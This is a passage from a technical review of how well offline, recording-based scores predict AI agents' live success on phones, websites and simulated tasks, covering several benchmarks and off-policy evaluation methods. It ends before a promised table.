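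The same offline score can be too low or too high, depending on the live environment. Suppose that at each step of a five-step task, an agent shown the recorded screen chooses a valid action 90% of the time, but the recorded action only 72% of the time. If its steps are independent, it passes offline 19% of the time (0.72⁵). In a live app with equally easy screens, it would complete the task 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if it never corrected a mistake. If pop-ups and unfamiliar screens reduced its valid choices to 70%, it would succeed only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), slightly less often than it passes offline.

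### Higher scores on real phones

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the delivery company Meituan found that agents did better live than offline. They trained two agents to use popular Chinese apps and recorded 109 tasks averaging five steps. An agent passed a task offline only if all its actions exactly matched the recording. In the live test, the agents operated real Android phones remotely, and GPT-4o judged the full record of each run.

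| Agent | Step accuracy | Task success, offline | Task success, real phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' freedom to explore and recover from errors on a real phone. This is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways that could have caused some or all of the gap.

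The live test used only 86 of the 109 tasks, because the others had problems such as failed logins. If the agents had failed all 23 excluded tasks offline, their offline scores on the remaining 86 would have been about 37%, 51% and 60%. The live advantage would then almost disappear for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and reverse for both UItron agents. This is an extreme case, but the paper does not give offline scores for the 86 tasks alone. The published offline percentages also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 116, not 109, which makes it less certain what tasks the comparison covers.

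The agents differed too. Zeng and colleagues say they used versions with extra reinforcement learning for live tests and versions without it for offline ones, so the UItron agents' gains could come from the extra training. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which another team built, appears to be the same model in both tests. Its gain of 9.6 points is the largest of the three, but with 86 tasks the standard error of its live score alone is about five points. GPT-4o may also have marked some failed runs as successes. The results support the idea that exact matching underrates agents, but they are a poor guide to how much.

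### Early comparisons on websites

An older study, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024), kept the tasks more constant. It tested agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, using both the recordings and the live websites. The researchers updated dates in tasks such as booking flights and replaced tasks that no longer worked. A person watched each live run, blocked harmful actions and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

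Zheng and colleagues' agent, SeeAct, uses GPT-4V to look at a page and describe the next action. It must then match this description to a button or field on the page. In one version, GPT-4V chose from a list of candidates, and in another, a person identified the element that GPT-4V meant. They compared both versions with GPT-4, which saw only text, and FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web's recordings.

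| Agent | Offline, no errors allowed | Offline, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, with a person's help | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |
| SeeAct, choosing from a list | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

With no errors allowed, the offline score was too low for every agent. SeeAct passed three tasks offline when choosing from a list, but 34 on the live sites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks that can be completed in several ways, only one of which is in the recording. GPT-4V could also detect some of its own mistakes, such as a phone number in the wrong format.

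Allowing one error in offline scoring made the score for FLAN-T5-XL far too high but left the scores for both versions of SeeAct far too low. FLAN-T5-XL probably scored so high because it had been trained on sessions like those in the test, so its choices often matched the annotators'. When it made a mistake offline, the program returned it to the right page without penalty, whereas on a live site it had to find its own way back.

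Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 40 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, their updated version of part of Mind2Web. MindAct, an agent trained on Mind2Web's recordings, passed four tasks offline and three live. GPT-3.5 passed one offline and four live, and GPT-4 passed two offline and four live. With one error allowed, MindAct fell from ten tasks offline to five live, while GPT-3.5 rose from three to seven and GPT-4 from nine to ten.

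These differences are small, and Pan and colleagues point out that the two tests used different measures. An agent had to match every recorded action offline, but in the live test it only had to pass a set of "key nodes", the steps that any successful route must include. The tasks average 8.4 recorded steps but only 4.5 key nodes, so the live test was more forgiving. That makes MindAct's fall more notable, although *An Illusion of Progress?* warns that changes to websites can break key nodes, which would lower live scores. The two studies are not fully independent either, because Zheng and colleagues' FLAN-T5-XL agent followed MindAct's design. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, but they show how a recording can favour agents trained on similar recordings.

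### Interactive tasks turned into questions

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) found that static scores for AI assistants were much too high. It introduces a simulator in which an assistant sees through a person's smart glasses and gives spoken guidance, such as how to clean up a laboratory. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and carries out the instructions. A task succeeds only if the objects end up in the right state.

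Wang and colleagues also turned each of their 120 tasks into a static question. They used the same scenes, stopped the recording just before the assistant had to respond, and asked for a single answer. For example, one interactive task was to help someone fetch two bottles of coconut milk, and the matching static question was where the bottles were. An AI judge compared the answers with a reference answer. The table shows the averages across all 120 tasks for the eight models that took both tests.

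| Model | Static questions | Interactive tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | 27.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% | 10.8 |

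The difference also varied greatly between the six types of task and was largest for "prevention" tasks, in which the assistant must warn someone who is about to make a mistake. The eight models averaged 67.5% on the static versions and 28.1% on the interactive ones. One static question shows a person about to put dough in the oven and asks whether the assistant should interrupt. A model can infer from the question that something may be wrong, and it doesn't have to decide when to speak. In the interactive task, the assistant has to notice the problem unprompted.

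For "decision" tasks, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers, the averages were close, at 65.0% static and 60.6% interactive. These tasks often depend on a single judgement, so asking for one answer removes less of the difficulty. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the interactive version, at 85% against 70%. That difference is three tasks and could be chance, but the interactive version lets an assistant check the result of its advice and correct it.

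Wang and colleagues say that models passed large groups of tasks in only one form. The results for each type of task imply that Fable 5.1 passed at least 27 of the 120 tasks only as static questions and at least three only as interactive tasks. At least a quarter of its results therefore changed with the form of the test.

Part of the gap arises because answering a static question requires less than completing a task. Saying where two bottles are is only one step in helping someone collect them, and a person who answers that question well may still give confusing directions. The reference answers also used only facts available before the recording stopped, whereas assistants in the interactive tasks sometimes asked the person to look around or turn a package over to reveal its label. Wang and colleagues counted static questions that lacked enough evidence as failures, which can only have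 lowered the static scores. The results are therefore good evidence that answering a question about a recording is easier than completing the task, but they don't show how much a phone agent's step-by-step score would overstate its live performance.

Using Gemini to control the simulated person is a less likely explanation for the low interactive scores. Wang and colleagues repeated 36 tasks with three human participants in Gemini's role. The four assistants they tested averaged 29.4% with the humans and 27.1% with Gemini.

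### Equal averages with different outcomes

Upward and downward errors can cancel out in an average, as they partly did for MobiBench. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when the same command-line agents attempted the same tasks in two modes. In one mode, the agent received complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user revealed the requirements gradually, made corrections and decided whether to authorise risky actions. Both modes used a real computing environment, so the study does not compare recordings with live tests.

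Across eleven models and 101 tasks, the average success rate was 47.4% with complete instructions and 46.8% with the scripted user, but 36.5% of matched runs had different outcomes. About 17.9% changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure, so the changes almost cancelled out. If results in the two modes had been unrelated, about 50% of the outcomes would have differed.

Some of these changes would have occurred even under the same conditions, because agents' results vary from run to run. In InteractiveWorld, pairs of human participants working with the same assistant got different results on about 15% of tasks. REALCLI used different tasks and agents, so that figure is only a rough guide to its variation, and the share of the 36.5% that comes from the change of mode is unknown.

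Some of the changes weren't random, however. Kimi K3's success rate rose by 8.9 points with the scripted user, while Hy3's fell by 7.9. Liu and colleagues found that the user's messages helped when they pointed out a requirement the agent had missed, and hurt when the agent treated a new instruction as replacing the whole goal.

A success rate alone would not distinguish an agent that asked before deleting files from one that didn't. Among successful runs with the scripted user, 91% failed at least one check of how the agent had worked with that user, such as whether it asked for permission or explained a risk.

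*EgoUseBench* (2026) found a similar result when comparing two conditions it calls "offline" and "online". In both, the agent starts from the same website state and must bring the site to the same final state, so "offline" does not mean scoring against recorded actions. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 83 of 200 tasks offline and 82 online, but its result differed on 53 tasks, with 27 completed only offline and 26 only online.

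Complete instructions do not always make a test easier. *EgoBench* (2026), which tests assistants on first-person video, found that giving every instruction in a single turn did not significantly improve accuracy. It even lowered accuracy for models that were weak at planning, because a simulated user who presents one requirement at a time does part of their planning.

### Whether a constant correction could work

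Testers might try to correct an offline score by multiplying it by a fixed number. The table shows the multiplier that would have turned each agent's offline score into its live or interactive score.

| Comparison | Smallest multiplier | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, exact match | 1.1 (UItron-7B) | 1.3 (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) |
| Zheng and colleagues, no errors allowed | 2.0 (FLAN-T5-XL) | 12.0 (GPT-4) |
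| Zheng and colleagues, one error allowed | 0.4 (FLAN-T5-XL) | 3.1 (SeeAct, choosing from a list) |
| Pan and colleagues, no errors allowed | 0.75 (MindAct) | 4.0 (GPT-3.5) |
| Wang and colleagues, static questions | 0.4 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 0.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The extreme multipliers partly reflect very low offline scores, since GPT-4 passed only one of Zheng and colleagues' 90 tasks offline. But no single plausible multiplier would fit all the agents even within that study. Applying GPT-4's multiplier of 12 to SeeAct with a person's help would predict a live success rate of 160%.

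A correction is more likely to work when the agents are similar and take the same test, as in InteractiveWorld, where the static scores were too high by an average of 24.4 points. Subtracting that amount from every model's static score would give predictions that miss its interactive score by 5.4 points on average, and multiplying every static score by 0.55 would reduce the average miss to 4.6 points. But predicting the average interactive score, 29.6%, for every model would miss by only 4.9 points without using the static scores at all. The corrections remove the average overestimate but are almost no help in predicting how these models differ from one another. They are also calculated from the interactive scores they are supposed to predict, so they would probably be less accurate for a new model.

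The power law that Wang and colleagues reported for AgentNetBench can fit better than a constant ratio because it lets the ratio between offline and live scores change as agents improve. But it still applies only to a particular live test. Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 raised OpenAI CUA's live success rate by about five points, while its offline score stayed the same. Any formula would therefore need refitting when the step limit changes, and probably also when the apps or the type of agent change. Each new fit requires live results from several agents, which reduces the saving from testing offline.

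Even if a correction gave the right success rate for every agent, the offline results could still be wrong about which tasks each agent completes. In REALCLI, the success rates in the two modes differ by just 0.6 points, but a developer who used one mode's results to decide which tasks needed work would be misled on more than a third of the runs.

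## Whether offline scores rank agents correctly

Someone choosing between agents can accept offline scores that are too high or too low, as long as the better agent gets the higher score. Offline scores usually rank two agents correctly when their live performance differs a lot, but they are much less reliable when it is close. Yang and colleagues published offline and live scores for 13 models. The offline scores put only one of the 48 pairs whose live success rates were at least ten points apart in the wrong order, compared with ten of the 28 closer pairs.

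### Step accuracy and human judgement

In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested phone agents on 309 goals in 37 Android apps. For each goal, a person set up the app, watched the agent work and judged whether it had succeeded. Sun and colleagues also recorded people completing the same goals and measured each agent's step accuracy on those recordings. The live and offline scores therefore cover the same goals, whereas many comparisons use recordings from one group of apps and live tests from another.

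The table shows six agents. Sun and colleagues trained the last four, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Agent | Step accuracy | Live success, judged by people | Live success, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 27.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.2% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| 1B model | 67.6% | 35.0% | 37.7% |
| 3B model | 70.7% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| 8B model | 70.7% | 42.1% | 48.5% |
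| 8B model with written reasoning | 72.8% | 47.3% | 53.6% |

They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation. This is the number of pairs of agents that two scores rank in the same order, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

Step accuracy had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the human judgements. The paper does not give the number of agents behind this figure, but it was probably nine. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and 0.72 then means that step accuracy put 31 pairs in the same order as people did and five in the opposite order, since (31 − 5)/36 = 0.72. Barring ties, nine is the smallest number of agents that could produce the paper's three correlations for AI judges, 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94. With nine agents, those judges would have ordered three, two and one pairs differently from people. The six agents in the table give a correlation of about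 0.8 for step accuracy. The other three may be versions trained on different amounts of data, which the paper also tests.

If there were nine agents, step accuracy picked the better agent in about 31 of 36 pairs, or 86%. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rankings based on step accuracy are generally unreliable. That conclusion seems harsh, but the table shows why a developer might still want a live test.

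The 3B and 8B models had the same step accuracy on the recordings, but the 3B model did better on live apps by 2.2 points, or about seven of the 309 goals. Three repeated tests of the 3B model had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap, although a different set of goals might reverse it. Training the 8B model to write out its reasoning raised its step accuracy by 2.1 points and its live success by 5.2. Step accuracy ranked the two versions of the 8B model correctly but was a poor guide to the size of the live improvement.

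The most serious ranking error concerns Qwen2.5-VL, which Sun and colleagues tested without further training. It was 18 points behind the 1B model on the recordings but four points ahead live. The likely reason, as with FLAN-T5-XL on Mind2Web, is that the 1B model had trained on sessions like those in the test. On the about 49 goals in types of app missing from DigiData's training sessions, Qwen2.5-VL had the highest success rate of the six agents, at 40.8%, and the 1B model had the lowest, at 18.4%.

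The AI judges ranked agents better than step accuracy did, but they replace only the person who checks the result, and the agents must still be run live. GPT-4o, the judge with the correlation of 0.94, ordered one pair of agents in the table differently from people. It ranked the agent based on GPT-4o above the 1B model, which people had scored seven points higher. It also scored the GPT-4o agent 10 points higher than people did, its largest overestimate for any agent.

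Sun and colleagues still used step accuracy to choose which saved version of a model to send for human testing.

### Two ways to keep the agent's own history

Semi-online evaluation shows the agent recorded screens but keeps the agent's own outputs in its history. When the agent makes a mistake, one version, SOEval from Qu and colleagues, substitutes the recorded action and continues. The other, Semi-Online Performance (SOP) from *UI-S1*, ends the task at the first action that differs from the recording.

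Suppose an agent attempts the five-step alarm task, taps the Timer tab by mistake at the second step, and otherwise follows the recording.

| Method | History at the third step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline scoring | The recorded first and second steps | Four of five steps correct |
| SOEval | The agent's own first step, then the recorded second step | Four of five steps correct |
| SOP | None, because the task has ended | One of five steps completed |

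SOP averages two numbers: progress, which is the share of each task the agent completes before its first mismatch, and the share of tasks it completes without any mismatch. If the agent had made its only mistake at the last step, its progress would have been 80% instead of 20%, while the other two methods would still have given it four out of five. Penalising early mistakes more heavily makes some sense, since they leave more of a real task unfinished. But an agent that would have pressed "back" and recovered gets no credit for recovering. The agent's history under SOP never contains a mistake, because the first one ends the test.

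### How well SOP predicts live success

*UI-S1* reports an R² of 0.934 between SOP and success on AndroidWorld. It reports a much lower R² for two ordinary offline scores: 0.470 for AndroidControl-High, in which the agent receives only the overall goal, and 0.398 for GUI Odyssey, a recorded dataset of phone tasks that span several apps.

The figure for SOP is hard to reproduce because the paper does not list the models behind it. The main results table has eleven entries with both scores, and a straight line fitted to all of them has an R² of only 0.57. Leaving out Qwen2.5VL-32B and OS-Genesis-7B raises it to 0.85, so the published figure probably comes from a smaller selection of models.

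Nine models have scores on all three recorded tests and on AndroidWorld, which allows a fairer comparison. They include Qwen2.5VL-7B and four versions that the UI-S1 team trained from it.

| Recorded test | R² with AndroidWorld | Rank correlation with AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| AndroidControl-High | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| GUI Odyssey | 0.27 | 0.52 |

SOP still ranks these models better than AndroidControl-High does, but only slightly. The clearest improvement is for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which had the second-highest AndroidControl-High score of the nine, 69.2%, but completed only 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks. SOP ranked it fifth, much closer to its live rank of sixth. Requiring an unbroken run seems to have revealed a weakness that step accuracy missed.

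However, SOP's R² depends almost entirely on the gap between two groups of models. Three models have SOP scores of 21 to 24 and live success rates of 30% to 34%. The other six have SOP scores of 5 to 14 and live success rates of 12% to 22%, and among those six the R² is almost exactly zero. SOP could therefore separate the strong models from the weak ones but not rank the weak ones.

Two of the three strong models may also have had an advantage on SOP. The UI-S1 team trained them with a method that, like SOP, keeps the model's own outputs in its history, and trained at least one of them on recordings from AndroidControl, which also supplies SOP's test tasks. Their live success rates rose from 14.9% to 30.4% and 34.0%, so their high SOP rankings were correct, but SOP might be less accurate for strong agents trained differently.

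### A rank correlation worked through

Qu and colleagues scored six models with both SOEval and ordinary step accuracy. They averaged each metric over five recorded datasets and compared the averages with the models' live success on AndroidWorld. SOEval had an R² of 0.62 with live success, compared with 0.48 for step accuracy, and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.66. The table shows each model's scores, with its rank in brackets.

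| Model | Live success | SOEval | Ordinary step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0% (1) | 71.7% (2) | 71.0% (2) |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% (2) | 67.4% (3) | 65.5% (3) |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9% (3) | 76.2% (1) | 74.1% (1) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0% (4) | 57.7% (5) | 54.5% (6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% (5) | 62.8% (4) | 60.4% (4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.0% (6) | 55.9% (6) | 56.7% (5) |

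For SOEval, each model's two ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35), or 0.77. For ordinary step accuracy, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(6 × 35), or 0.66.

Ordinary step accuracy and SOEval disagree about only one of the 15 pairs of models. Step accuracy ranks Qwen2.5-VL-3B above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, and SOEval ranks it below. SOEval orders this pair correctly, which is important because Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking's live success rate was 39 points higher.

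But this correction may come from an error in the paper. Another table in the same paper gives Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking a SOEval score of 54.8%, not 57.7%. The other four models in both tables have the same score in each, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. If 54.8% is right, SOEval ranks the six models exactly as ordinary step accuracy does, both rank correlations are 0.66, and SOEval's R² falls to 0.54.

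The sample is also too small to show much, even with the published figures. Six models can be ranked in 720 different orders. A score unrelated to live success would have a correlation of at least 0.77 in 37 of them, or about 5% of the time, and at least 0.66 about 9% of the time. With six models, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a correlation of at least 0.886, which only 12 of the 720 orders reach.

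Small changes in the data can change these correlations a lot. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the weakest model, SOEval and ordinary step accuracy both have a rank correlation of 0.60, and ordinary step accuracy has a slightly higher R² (0.67 against 0.65). The top three models' live scores are within 1.1 points of one another, which is less than two of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. If UI-Venus-Navi-72B had completed two more tasks, it would have come first, and SOEval's rank correlation would have been 0.94.

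Qu and colleagues describe SOEval as an approximation at the level of single steps, "not as a substitute for full online evaluation".

### Why a wide range of ability raises a correlation

Most published comparisons mix very weak agents with strong ones, which makes offline scores look more useful than they are for choosing between similar agents. R² equals 1 − *e*²/*s*², where *e* is the typical error when a fitted line predicts live success, and *s* is the standard deviation of the live success rates. If *e* is 5 points, R² is 0.89 when *s* is 15 points but 0.31 when *s* is 6 points, although the predictions are equally accurate.

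In *UI-S1*, for example, the eleven entries in the main table have live success rates between 12% and 34%, and these rates have an R² of 0.57 with SOP. Another table adds a very weak model (5.0%), a fairly weak one (13.1%) and a strong one (38.9%). Including these three raises R² to 0.77 but reduces the typical error only from 5.1 points to 4.7, so the higher R² would be almost no help to a developer comparing two agents.

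An offline score is more likely to rank two agents correctly when their live success rates are further apart. Suppose it predicts each agent's live success with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of about 5 points. It would correctly order two agents 20 points apart more than 99% of the time, but two agents 3 points apart only about 66% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' results for 13 models show this pattern. They measured step accuracy on a corrected sample of AndroidControl and live success on AndroidWorld, and tried to test every model the same way. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.86 across all 13 models, whose live success rates range from 3.5% to 42.6%, but only 0.22 among the seven models with rates between 25% and 35%. The table groups pairs of models by the difference in their live success rates, leaving out two pairs with equal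 rates.

| Difference in live success | Pairs | Pairs in the wrong order offline |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 5 to 10 points | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| 10 points or more | 48 | 1 (2%) |

For pairs of models less than 5 points apart, the offline scores ranked the two correctly only slightly more often than chance. Some of these errors come from noise rather than from the use of recordings. AndroidWorld scores are noisy enough that the live order of such close models may itself be wrong, and the offline sample was small, with 398 steps and a standard error of about 2.5 points.

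Some of the errors look systematic, however. In seven of the 11 wrongly ordered pairs, the model with the higher offline score was GUI-Libra-3B or GUI-Libra-7B, both of which Yang and colleagues had trained on recorded sessions. The 1B model had a similar advantage in DigiData.

Agents also seem to be harder to rank when they are of different kinds. Yang and colleagues tested ten single models on recordings of websites and on live websites, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.82. When they added three agents that combine a general model from OpenAI with a separate model for locating buttons, the correlation fell to 0.57. The agent based on GPT-4.1 scored below eight of the ten single models on the recordings but tied for first place on the live websites.

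The same caution applies to AgentNetBench, the desktop benchmark from Wang and colleagues. Its high rank correlation also came from models of very different ability.

### Choosing between versions of one agent

Successive versions of an agent usually have similar live success rates, which makes them hard to rank. But they also tend to have similar habits, which should make offline scores more comparable. Yang and colleagues prove a result that shows why shared habits help. For a task of up to *H* steps, they show that

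live success ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

Here *M* is the offline score, and *η* is the probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one. *C* is the largest ratio, for any screen, of how often the agent visits it to how often it appears in the recordings. The result assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings and that it fails only if it takes an invalid action.

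If *C* and *η* are about the same for every agent, a higher offline score means a higher guaranteed minimum success rate. If they differ, the order can reverse. For example, in a five-step task with *C* equal to 1, an agent that scores 0.90 offline and chooses other valid actions 8% of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time. An agent that scores 0.94 but chooses other valid actions only 1% of the time is guaranteed to succeed only 75% of the time. These are minimums, so the second agent could still perform better.

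The penalty mentioned earlier, which kept models close to their starting behaviour during reinforcement learning, should stop *C* and *η* from changing much. Across saved versions of the models, the rank correlation between offline scores and AndroidWorld success was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. Both figures combine versions of a 3B and a 7B model, so the size difference probably contributes to both correlations. It would not explain why the correlation was so much higher with the penalty.

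Another experiment shows how a small offline difference can mislead a developer. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues trained a 3B model in three ways. The first was ordinary training on recorded sessions, the second added examples without written reasoning, and the third also gave more weight to the action itself.

| Training method | Phone recordings | Website recordings | Live success on AndroidWorld |
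|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.7% | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| With examples without reasoning | 45.5% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Also giving more weight to actions | 44.5% | 32.0% | 13.0% |

Live success more than doubled, while the score on phone recordings fell slightly. The drop was about five steps out of 398 and could easily be chance, but a developer relying on that score would have had no reason to keep either change. Scores on website recordings ranked the three versions correctly, even though the live test was on phones. Using several recorded datasets may therefore be safer than relying on the one that most resembles the live test.

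A test's summary score can also hide mistakes that a live agent would make. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) studies selectors, models that score several possible actions so that an agent can take the best one. A common summary of these scores is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC pools actions from all screens, but a live agent chooses only among those on the current screen. If a selector gives the correct action 0.90 and a wrong action on the same screen 0.95, the agent makes a mistake, but AUROC barely falls because 0.90 is still higher than the scores of most wrong actions on other screens.

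In one experiment, removing part of a selector's training lowered its AUROC only from 0.957 to 0.934, but AndroidWorld success fell by 6.0 points, or about seven tasks. In another, a selector based on the GLM model had a slightly higher AUROC than one based on MiMo but a lower average success rate.

### Agents that give up early

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, found another way a weak agent can look good when judged step by step. They collected 1,000 runs on 200 tasks from five models that use tools such as web search and a command line. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Steps that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it.

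The model with the lowest success rate, Qwen3-4B, had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues explain that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, so it had less time to make more mistakes. For example, an agent that takes two correct steps, makes one mistake and stops has two-thirds of its steps correct. If it kept trying to finish and made four more mistakes, only two of its seven steps would be correct, although it would have failed the task either way. The stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did better on both measures, so the problem mainly affected the order of the weaker ones.

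An agent can also fail even when most of its steps are correct. In one of the four task groups, which tests software tool use over several turns, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct.

These experts judged the steps that each agent took in its own run, so an agent that stopped early had fewer steps to get wrong. On a recording, every agent faces the same steps even if it gives up, but giving up may lower its score only slightly. If an agent declares the alarm task impossible at the second step, an ordinary scoring program marks that step wrong and then shows the third screen as though the agent had continued. The agent could still get four out of five for a task it would have abandoned. SOP and MobiBench avoid this problem by failing the task at the first wrong action.

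## Whether a recording can cover what a new agent does

Offline scores can mislead because a new agent takes actions and reaches screens that the recordings lack. Researchers in medicine, marketing and robotics face the same problem when it would be expensive or dangerous to try a new way of making decisions. Off-policy evaluation is the theory of estimating a new decision-maker's results from logs of another's decisions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The logging policy is the person or agent who made the recordings, and the target policy is the agent under test.

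### Reweighting recorded runs

The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new agent would have been likely to produce. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied it to sequences of decisions. The weight of a run with *T* steps is

*w* = [π(*a*₁)/*b*(*a*₁)] × [π(*a*₂)/*b*(*a*₂)] × … × [π(*a*ₜ)/*b*(*a*ₜ)], with *t* = *T* in the last factor

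Here π(*a*) is the probability that the new agent would take the recorded action at that step, and *b*(*a*) is the probability that the logging policy would take it. If *R* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure, the estimated success rate from *n* runs is (1/*n*) Σ*wᵢRᵢ*. A run counts twice if the new agent is twice as likely as the logging policy to produce it. The tester doesn't need a model of the app, because the app responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, so its behaviour cancels out of the formula.

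The estimate is right on average only if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new agent might take, and if the tester knows what those chances were. Precup and colleagues point out that these probabilities may be unavailable for complex agents. They offer another method that doesn't need them, but it still requires the logs to keep including every action in every state.

Even when the logs meet these conditions, the weights can become very large. Suppose the logging agent chose at random between two buttons at each of ten steps, and the new agent always taps the first. A run in which the logging agent tapped the first button every time has a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, at each step, so its weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Every other run has a weight of 0. With 1,000 recorded runs, there is a 38% chance that none of them matches, which gives an estimated success rate of 0%. If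 exactly one run matches and it succeeded, the estimate is 102%.

If the new agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error from those 1,000 runs is about 72 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 205,000 recorded runs or 100 live ones. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. Dividing by the total weight instead of *n* makes the estimate steadier but biased. In this example, a single matching run would then give an estimate of 0% or 100%.

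The weights are far more extreme for agents built on language models. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with the models that had produced the logs on four text-based tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in wording that don't affect the outcome, but the formula doesn't separate these from differences that do.

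### Why one demonstration is not enough

A recorded dataset with one human demonstration per task fails both conditions. Nobody knows how likely the person was to tap each button, and the recording shows only one action on each screen. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) treats logging policies that always make the same choice in a given situation as a case of this problem, since their logs don't show the results of other actions. Its estimator can use logs in which the policy made different choices in nearly identical situations, but a single demonstration rarely provides these.

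If a tester applies the formula anyway and assumes that the person was certain to take each recorded action, every *b*(*a*) is 1. The estimate is then the probability that the agent reproduces the whole demonstration, which is the same as its task success rate on a recorded dataset that accepts one path and allows no errors. In the earlier five-step example, the agent passed 19% of the time offline but would succeed 59% of the time in an equally easy live app, because in 40% of attempts it would succeed by a route that wasn't recorded.

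Recording the same demonstration again would not show the results of actions it leaves out. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves this for single decisions, such as which film to recommend. When one policy's recorded decisions are used to estimate a new policy's reward, the bias is equal in size to the new policy's expected reward from actions the recorded policy never takes, and collecting more data from the recorded policy does not reduce it.

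The direction of the bias depends on how the tester assigns rewards, because the formula gives unrecorded actions a reward of zero. Those actions all count as failures if success earns 1 and failure earns 0, but as successes if success earns 0 and failure earns -1. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a good policy has a true score of -0.1 and a bad one has a true score of -0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions at least 60% of the time, the procedure may select it even with unlimited data.

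### What a model of the environment adds

The main alternative is to learn a model of the environment from the logs and run the new agent in it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this gives steadier estimates than importance sampling because it doesn't multiply ratios. But the model may be wrong, and its error usually can't be measured from the logs.

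A doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the logs to correct it. For a single decision, it is

estimate = predicted result for the new agent + *w* × (actual result − predicted result for the recorded action)

Suppose the logging agent tapped each of two buttons half the time, and the new agent always taps the first. The model predicts that the first button succeeds 60% of the time, but the actual rate is 70%. Half of the logged runs used this button. Each of them gets a weight of 2, and the prediction is 10 points too low on average, so the average correction across all runs is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 points, which brings the estimate to 70%. Importance sampling would also give 70% on average, but with about twice the variance.

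Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the method is accurate for single decisions if the tester has a good model of either the rewards or the logging policy. Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences. However, the method cannot correct predictions about actions missing from the logs. If the logging agent had never tapped the first button, the estimate would have stayed at the reward model's 60%.

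Liu and colleagues tested these methods on language-model agents. They also trained a model to predict what an agent would observe after each action, and had the agent under test interact with it. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of agents matched the ranking by their true results, across six comparisons.

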